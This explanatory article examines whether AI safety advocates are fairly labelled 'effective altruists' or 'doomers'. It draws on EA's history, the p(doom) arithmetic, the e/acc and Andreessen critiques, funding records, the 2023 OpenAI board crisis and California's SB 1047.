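# Is it fair to call AI safety advocates "effective altruists" or "doomers"?

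## What the two labels mean and how they became terms of attack

AI safety advocates argue publicly for research, rules or restraint to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They include computer scientists, company executives, philosophers and campaigners, who disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it. Opponents of AI regulation often call them "effective altruists" or "doomers", and senior US officials have done the same since September 2026. Effective altruists follow a charitable movement that began around 2009, and doomers are pessimists. A person can be one without being the other, and can argue for AI rules without being either.

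### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Effective altruism (EA) is the attempt to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then to act on the answer. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The name came three years later. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from that group and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group, coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Malaria bednets are the standard example of the method, and *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the average cost of saving a child's life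 with them at about $5,500.

EA has no membership list. The same introduction lists four principles: attention to how much good an action does, impartiality between people near and far, openness to changing one's mind, and acceptance that helping one cause means not helping another. Anyone who applies them is taking part, whatever the cause and however small the gift. By that standard, many people are effective altruists without knowing it, while a stricter standard counts only people who call themselves effective altruists. The choice of standard can settle a dispute over whether someone belongs. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) places Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "among the very first EAs", while *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Amodei has never identified as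 one.

Effective altruism expanded from bednets to AI because its adherents look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. Advanced AI is a large problem if it could harm everyone alive, and larger still to a longtermist, who holds that protecting people who may live far in the future is a leading moral priority. It also looked neglected. The movement's introduction compares a few thousand researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values, with hundreds of thousands or more working to make the systems more powerful. Tractability is the criterion most open to dispute.

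Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025), was for years sceptical of funding AI risk work and EA organisations. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, September 2016) describes how he came to advocate funding both. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority that year, though global health was still its largest area in 2019, at more than $327 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. Open Philanthropy also conceded "much room for debate" about ranking AI so high, and warned that publicising the risk could contribute to inaccurate press coverage and premature regulation.

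Some ordinary members moved in the same direction. Global poverty clearly led the first EA Survey, in 2015. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and that 54% of those (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. By 2024, AI risk and global health had similar support. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that 35% of some 1,850 respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% called global health one. The most engaged members lean further towards AI, which helps to explain why outsiders, who mostly meet the movement's organisers and spokespeople, see the whole movement as an AI campaign.

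Longtermism overlaps with concern about AI but isn't required for it. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about people already born. When a reader raised that objection, Pedersen and Moss replied that respondents who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to "longtermist" causes. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey's wording included global catastrophic risks among longtermist causes. Their other finding is better evidence of a link. Respondents who agreed that the very long-term future matters most tended to give AI a higher priority. However, the membership is split into two camps on whether the very long-term future does matter most.

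The rationalists, an online and Bay Area community around the forum LessWrong, are a third group, and they took up the subject before EA existed. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) names the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as their founder. He opened a mailing list on superintelligence in 2001, eight years before Giving What We Can began. Friendships, jobs and donors have since tied the rationalists to EA closely enough that *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) calls the whole rationalist community "the EA formation". That shorthand is convenient for describing a social scene but is a poor guide to what any one person in it thinks.

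AI safety research is a field that EA money and people helped build, at places such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped found at Berkeley, and inside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those company jobs are evidence against equating EA with opposition to AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants far more restraint than the companies do and regards EA as an obstacle to it. Olvera (2026), writing from inside the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that the public judges it by its "loudest minority", since many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

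### "Doomer" and p(doom)

"Doomer" began as internet slang for people who expect civilisation to break down through oil shortage, ecological collapse or war, and who often see little point in trying to stop it. In arguments over AI, it usually means someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The word also suggests fatalism, which fits safety advocates badly, since someone who lobbies for a safety law presumably thinks the law could help.

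People in these arguments quote their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Two people who give the same number may have different disasters and time spans in mind. More important for the label, people who think catastrophe is likely can vote the same way as people who believe only that it is possible enough to guard against.

Suppose a safety-testing rule would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. For someone whose p(doom) is 90%, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points. For someone at 5%, it lowers the chance by half a point. On a simple reckoning of costs and benefits, the rule is worth having when

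p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk which the rule removes, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the rule. With r at one tenth, the person at 90% should back the rule if the loss is more than about 11 times the cost, and the person at 5% if it is more than 200 times. A rule that costs a thousandth of the loss therefore wins both votes. A measure with the same effect that costs a fiftieth of the loss wins only the first. It follows that support for modest testing rules tells an observer very little about someone's p(doom), while support for a costly ban tells rather more. Only the person at 90% is a doomer in the usual sense of the word.

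Critics of AI safety are right to challenge this calculation. If L is the end of humanity, an advocate can set it so high that even a one-in-a-million chance would justify almost any measure to prevent it. The argument then depends on how the 5% was estimated.

### FTX, e/acc and Andreessen

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas. In November 2022 its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, the company could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm, Alameda Research, spend about $8 billion of customers' money. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

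Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried had been EA's "standard bearer", as Scribner puts it, and a large donor to its causes, including AI safety. He also had a personal connection to the movement, which Torres, who regards EA as a dangerous cult, dates to a lunch with MacAskill in 2012. Because Bankman-Fried had said he sought wealth in order to give it away, critics could argue that the philosophy had excused his crime, although EA's own introduction rejects the idea that ends justify means. Recipients of his donations had to explain money that turned out to belong to other people, and the movement began to argue over whether to keep its name. People who wanted to discredit an AI safety advocate could now use "EA" to link them to a convicted fraudster. The scandal is fair evidence about how carefully EA's leaders chose their associates, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

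A rival movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, already called its opponents "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022 in a post quoted in RealClearBooks' 2024 reprint of *Tech Strikes Back*. Its name is a play on effective altruism, and its aim was to build AI as fast as possible. Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presents e/acc as Verdon's counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", and the original *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, names AI safety and EA as e/acc's chief adversaries. Some prominent investors added "e/acc" to their online names. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later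 applied "decel" to Donald Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the dispute to a much larger audience with an essay in June 2023. Shin (2023), *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he told an interviewer he had written it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen (2023), *Why AI Will Save the World*, centers on an idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". Devout Baptists wanted the United States to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen argues that in AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source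 developers.

This argument does not assume that anyone in the first group is dishonest, or even mistaken. Sincere campaigners create the demand for a law, and large companies, which can afford the lawyers and compliance staff, shape its details. Economists call the result regulatory capture. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", but he writes that it left the same banks much larger. He adds that advocates of restraint offer no test that could prove them wrong and no way to tell when the danger zone is near, so their precautions have no natural limit. On this view, restraint also does harm by delaying cures and causing the United States to lose ground to China.

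Andreessen's case is serious, and much of it holds up despite his rhetoric. But his argument about regulatory capture concerns who gains from a rule, not whether the danger is real. It is a reason to read a bill closely for burdens on small developers. His demand for a test is fair, but his own premise, that AI cannot want anything because it is not alive, is no easier to test. Another investor, writing in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, objected that he had psychoanalyzed his opponents instead of answering them.

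Andreessen grants that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, but he impugns their motives repeatedly. He suggests that AI scientists who voice fear are boasting of their own importance, and he says professional safety experts "are paid to be doomers". He also says that AI risk as a whole has become an apocalyptic cult, whose donors until recently included Bankman-Fried. He applies "doomer" even to people who worry about misinformation or jobs, who may have no view on extinction. Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave to support his charge that universities pay people to attack AI, and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits along with some concerns.

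Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) four months later. In it, he wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" first among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign", alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and put @BasedBeffJezos first in his list of patron saints. He wrote that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but a few lines later he attributed *ressentiment*, a bitterness that warps values, to the people who hold those ideas. Readers who accept that explanation can dismiss those people's views without considering their reasons.

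### Four claims, and what makes a smear

Someone who calls an advocate an "effective altruist" or a "doomer" may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding: EA donors pay this person | Grant databases, tax filings, campaign-finance records | Whether the money changed the person's views |
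| Membership: this person belongs to EA | Self-description, a signed pledge, a career in EA organisations | What this member thinks about AI |
| Belief: this person thinks catastrophe likely | Published forecasts, speeches, survey answers | Whether the belief is correct |
| Motive: this person wants money, status or power | Private messages, choices made at personal cost, views held before the pay began | Usually a great deal, since motives mix |

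Most people who misuse the labels prove one claim and then treat a different one as proven too. About 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey gave AI risk top or near-top priority, so someone who guesses that a given effective altruist ranks the problem high will usually be right. But the survey question was about resources, not the likelihood of catastrophe, and someone who puts that likelihood at 5% could give the same answer as someone who puts it at 90%.

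The inference from funding to motive is weaker. "Paid to be doomers" implies that the money produced the belief, but a funder who worries about AI will also seek out people who were already worried, and the grant records look the same either way. Dates can help distinguish the two explanations, because a researcher who published the same warning years before the first grant did not get the opinion from the grant. Comparing grant recipients with people who hold the same view but receive no money for it can also help.

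A label is a smear when it is false, or when it is true but used to dismiss an argument it has no bearing on. Calling someone EA-funded when they have never received EA money is a smear of the first kind. For the second, suppose an economist who is an effective altruist calculates what a bill would cost small firms, and a lobbyist replies only that she is an EA. The reply is a smear because anyone can check her arithmetic without knowing where she gives her money.

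The public often has to rely on an advocate's judgement, as when a researcher gives a personal estimate of extinction risk, describes a confidential test of an AI system, or asks for a seat on a body that will write the rules. Funding and affiliation are then proper evidence about how far to trust that judgement. Sponsors also influence which arguments get made. A senator who hears ten witnesses funded by the same donor has heard fewer independent opinions than it seems, even if each witness is honest. Asking about funding is ordinary diligence, and it applies equally to Andreessen, who asks readers to trust his judgement that AI will not turn on its makers and closes *Why AI Will Save the World* by promising his firm's money to the people building it.

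## Records of money: who funds AI safety work and who funds its opponents

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which gave more than $400 million to the field in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. All donors together gave about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure and is also 80,000 Hours' main funder, but the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives roughly the same figure, based on Coefficient's public list of grants.

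### Coefficient's share

The bulletin covers ten other funders. Its figures, in millions of dollars and for AI safety only, are these:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee |
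| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Five smaller funds | 19 | 30 | Various |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 | |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply 56% in 2026. These percentages are rough because Longview's 2026 figure is a half-year total doubled, and some money appears twice because one listed funder gave to another.

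EA-linked funders account for a larger share than Coefficient alone, since Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several of the smaller funds also have close ties to the movement. The funders most clearly outside EA are the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, funds with his wife. The two organisations together account for about 2% of the 2025 total and 15% of the 2026 total. Schmidt Sciences is the clearest case in these records of an organisation funding safety research with money from outside EA. It made 27 AI safety grants in 2025, although its wider AI programme leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress.

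Coefficient's share falls further if the total includes work inside AI companies and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but about $250 million from companies and governments would have brought Coefficient's 2025 share below half. If companies employed 500 safety researchers at $1 million each, including salaries and computing, the share would be 38%. The right total depends on the accusation. Company researchers seldom campaign for laws, so Coefficient's share of charitable funding better indicates who pays for public advocacy. Critics are right that this advocacy depends heavily on a few donors.

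Their case is weaker when they treat Coefficient as a fund for AI alarm. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the roughly $6 billion Coefficient had given by mid-2026 went to other causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had now committed $4.5 billion over three years to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Of that, $1 billion is for 2026, about the same as the year's AI budget, and $2 billion of the rest is for malaria. Individual grants are also similar in size. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, while a $62.6 million grant in 2026 paid for mosquito nets for 27 million people in Nigeria.

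### What the "$1 billion" counts

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with AI and human extinction. According to Weiss-Blatt, much of their money comes from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

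Weiss-Blatt sets out the arithmetic in a post quoted in *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks. Two earlier summaries of public data had put the total at $500 million and $883 million, but neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which Weiss-Blatt described as "over $1 Billion".

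Without FLI, neither sum reaches $1 billion. FLI's $665 million was essentially one gift of cryptocurrency, which Buterin made in 2021, and receiving money is not the same as spending it on changing minds. The total covers research on the risk as well as publicity about it. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, which share a subject and often a donor but do not necessarily coordinate. It places a laboratory that works out how to test AI models in the same "ecosystem" as a group lobbying for a moratorium.

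The $1 billion figure was a reasonable rough estimate of what a few donors had given to the whole field over several years, but it is now too low, since Coefficient alone plans to give that much in 2026. No evidence supports it as the price of a propaganda campaign. Sacks's evidence that the campaign had worked was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including their media and recent experience of economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of EA, made a better objection to Roytburg. He argued that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires paid to spread.

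### Fellows in Congress and in newsrooms

Reporters have paid particular attention to grants that place people in other organisations. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, Bordelon (2023) found that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Bordelon used documents, interviews and the fellows' biographies on Horizon's website. Three senators who led on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring licences for AI developers.

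US law has let nonprofits pay for such fellows since 1970, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also does so. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices, and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon's most useful evidence was an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks", but that no particular worldview was expected. This is not a test of belief, but it makes the claim of complete neutrality harder to accept.

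Bordelon also traced direct grants, including two totaling $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, later a sponsor of California's AI safety bill SB 1047. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023. In April, the month of the first RAND grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND said its funders did not influence its recommendations.

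Grant records cannot show that the money caused the belief, although the sequence looks bad for RAND. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was already a leading figure among effective altruists. The records can show that money enabled people with a certain belief to work in the offices where senators' staff write laws.

Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) added that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives,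 and Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already held that view. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Drafts and emails could settle this, and comparing Banks with similar senators who had no fellow would help. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of EA, and that some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

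The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also examined donor funding of journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters' salaries at outlets including Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and its largest donor is Open Philanthropy. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent subjects. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that neither Tarbell nor its donors have any say over what fellows write.

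The review lacked a comparison group. AI reporters without fellowships write about safety and regulation too, and editors everywhere like bad news. The Examiner also counted stories about deepfakes, misinformation and bigoted AI models as coverage that suits effective altruists. Yet Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had complained to Bordelon that EA money was pushing bias and misinformation off the agenda. If stories about extinction and bias both count as evidence of EA influence, almost any critical story about AI will qualify. The paper's point about staffing is stronger. NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. In a shrinking industry, a donor who pays for one kind of reporter changes what gets covered, even if nobody interferes with the copy.

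### One chain of ties, link by link

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a more ambitious accusation in October 2026. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Much of its case concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed in July 2026, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Wang connects both nonprofits to EA.

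| Link | Kind of tie | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016 | Forum account and talk | He took part in the movement |
| Hedley was a director at Longview, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | Past job | He worked for an EA-linked funder, but from 2024, after FTX had collapsed |
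| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient | Current role at a grantee | An indirect financial tie, if the role is paid |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which Jason Crawford founded | Past job | Very little |
| Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First, which gets most of its own from Anthropic | Shared donation | He and Anthropic supported the same committee; no money reached him |
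| Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters | Direct grant | EA-linked money helps to pay for Encode |

Only the link between Encode and the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows money reaching either nonprofit. It is fair to say that Encode has EA-linked funding and that Hedley has a long history in the movement. The case against Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, is weak. The Roots of Progress Institute exists to promote technological progress, so a job there is poor evidence of a plan to hold technology back.

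Wang calls Crawford a "fellow effective altruist", which implies that Adler is one too. But none of these links shows Hedley, Adler or Crawford accepting the name himself. Moskovitz, by contrast, has publicly identified with EA, as the Washington Examiner noted. Whatever Hedley and Adler call themselves, their careers don't explain why 1,300 people at several rival companies signed the letter.

Wang also points out that Anthropic ranks first or second among donors to two congressmen, one from each party, who introduced AI bills two days after the break-in became public. US law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates. These rankings add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee, so they are evidence that people at Anthropic support the congressmen, but only weak evidence that the company bought influence.

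### What Anthropic's shares may add

Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 could lead to donations much larger than any so far. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive more than twice what 80,000 Hours estimates philanthropists had given it in total by mid-2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches share donations by its 5,300 employees.

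Much of this money may arrive late or not at all. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls the pledge "voluntary and revocable". The article's lower figure reflects the share price before the flotation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that figure covers all causes, and Pollard found that global health and animal welfare charities were preparing for the money too.

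An AI safety charity funded by Anthropic shares has a stake in Anthropic's success. Existing donors may be in a similar position. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. If so, this counts against the simplest version of the charge that they fund alarm for profit, because a real slowdown would probably shrink their fortunes. But it supports a subtler worry, that grantees will be lenient towards Anthropic or favour rules that its rivals find harder to meet. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, but the causes they support still benefit when Anthropic does well.

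### The opponents' money

Opponents of AI regulation also have rich backers, many of whom build AI or invest in it. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were calling the AI safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The standard that clears Adler applies here too. Brockman's gift came from him and his wife, so "backed by OpenAI" is imprecise, although the president of a company has an obvious interest in the laws that govern it.

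Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill to impose safety duties on the largest AI developers. Some of the advertising against him attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration authorities, and did not explain why AI investors wanted him to lose. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among the super PAC's backers.

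In February 2026 Anthropic entered the same contest on the other side, announcing a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This direct corporate donation is a clearer case of a company trying to influence the rules for its own industry than anything in the Horizon story. A company can both believe in a rule and profit from it, and the same is true of Leading the Future's backers.

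Comparing Coefficient's $1 billion a year with Leading the Future's $100 million overstates the safety side's relative strength. Most of Coefficient's AI money pays for research, training and policy work, and US charities may not spend on elections at all, while a super PAC can spend all its money on defeating particular politicians.

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, asking about their funding and any links to Musk. One of them, Encode, denied that Musk was behind it. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private communications about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed FLI, and in that case the suspicion had some basis, since Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015. It is reasonable to ask who funds a critic, but demanding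 the critic's correspondence about a bill goes well beyond funding, and a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to resist it. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC News's coverage of the subpoenas was by a Tarbell fellow whose salary comes partly from FLI, which NBC disclosed to its readers.

Dates give some evidence about whether the views of the largest donors on each side came from their financial interests. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the investment cannot have produced the concern, though it may since have affected which rules he favors. Andreessen was already a software investor by 2011, the latest date by which he had begun arguing that software would transform the economy for the better. That was long before Leading the Future existed, but the dates don't show whether his investments shaped his belief.

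## Case histories: the OpenAI board, California's SB 1047, and the attacks on Anthropic

The event people most often blame on effective altruism is the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Four of the company's six directors voted to remove him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and three of the four had lost their seats.

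### The firing of Sam Altman

Two of the four had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she moved to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had sat on the board of the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism. OpenAI itself had also received EA money. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, as Scribner notes, and Karnofsky took a board seat as part of the deal. Toner joined the board in 2021, the year he left.

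Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world. Others called the firing an "EA coup", meaning that people who feared AI had tried to halt the company that was building it fastest.

Toner and McCauley needed two more votes to remove Altman. Those votes came from Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Neither had a known career in EA.

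The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples, which left room for speculation. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days during the crisis, wrote that he had asked about the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Toner gave examples on a TED podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. The paper compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, so safety played some part in the quarrel. But her complaint was that a board cannot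 supervise a chief executive who misleads it, and a director with no opinion about AI could say the same.

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his firing. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released the full report, and it had an interest in denying that safety was the problem.

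Sworn testimony is better evidence. In a deposition made public in 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the three independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that D'Angelo, or all three together, had asked him for supporting screenshots. Reuters reported from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the firing, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors also criticised his honesty.

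This testimony has weaknesses. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, so their accounts are not independent, and both now run rival AI companies. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Still, the two insiders who supplied much of the case against Altman were senior builders of the technology, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders were trying to shut it down.

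The best evidence for the EA reading comes from after the vote. The board discussed a merger with Anthropic, and Sutskever recalled that other directors favoured it. Toner disputed this in a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, and denied arranging the call with Anthropic. Sutskever also testified that when executives warned the company might collapse, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. OpenAI's charter does put humanity's benefit ahead of the company's, but few ordinary directors would have been so calm about the prospect of collapse. EA may help explain why Toner was willing to risk the company, but it poorly explains why four directors stopped trusting Altman.

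### SB 1047 and its sponsors

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a more direct attempt to restrain AI companies. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with costly modified versions. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue.

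In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047 had three: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security Project Action, which usually campaigns for guaranteed incomes and curbs on monopolies. Opponents could most easily tie the Center for AI Safety to EA. Open Philanthropy had added about $4 million in 2023 to its earlier grant to the center, and Bankman-Fried's FTX had given it $6.5 million before collapsing.

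Opponents used these connections against the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed it to an "illusion" of existential risk spread by "delusional think-tanks". Others pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and could have sold services to developers who had to comply. This raised a fair question about a conflict of interest. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature, which is some evidence that he wasn't pushing it for the money.

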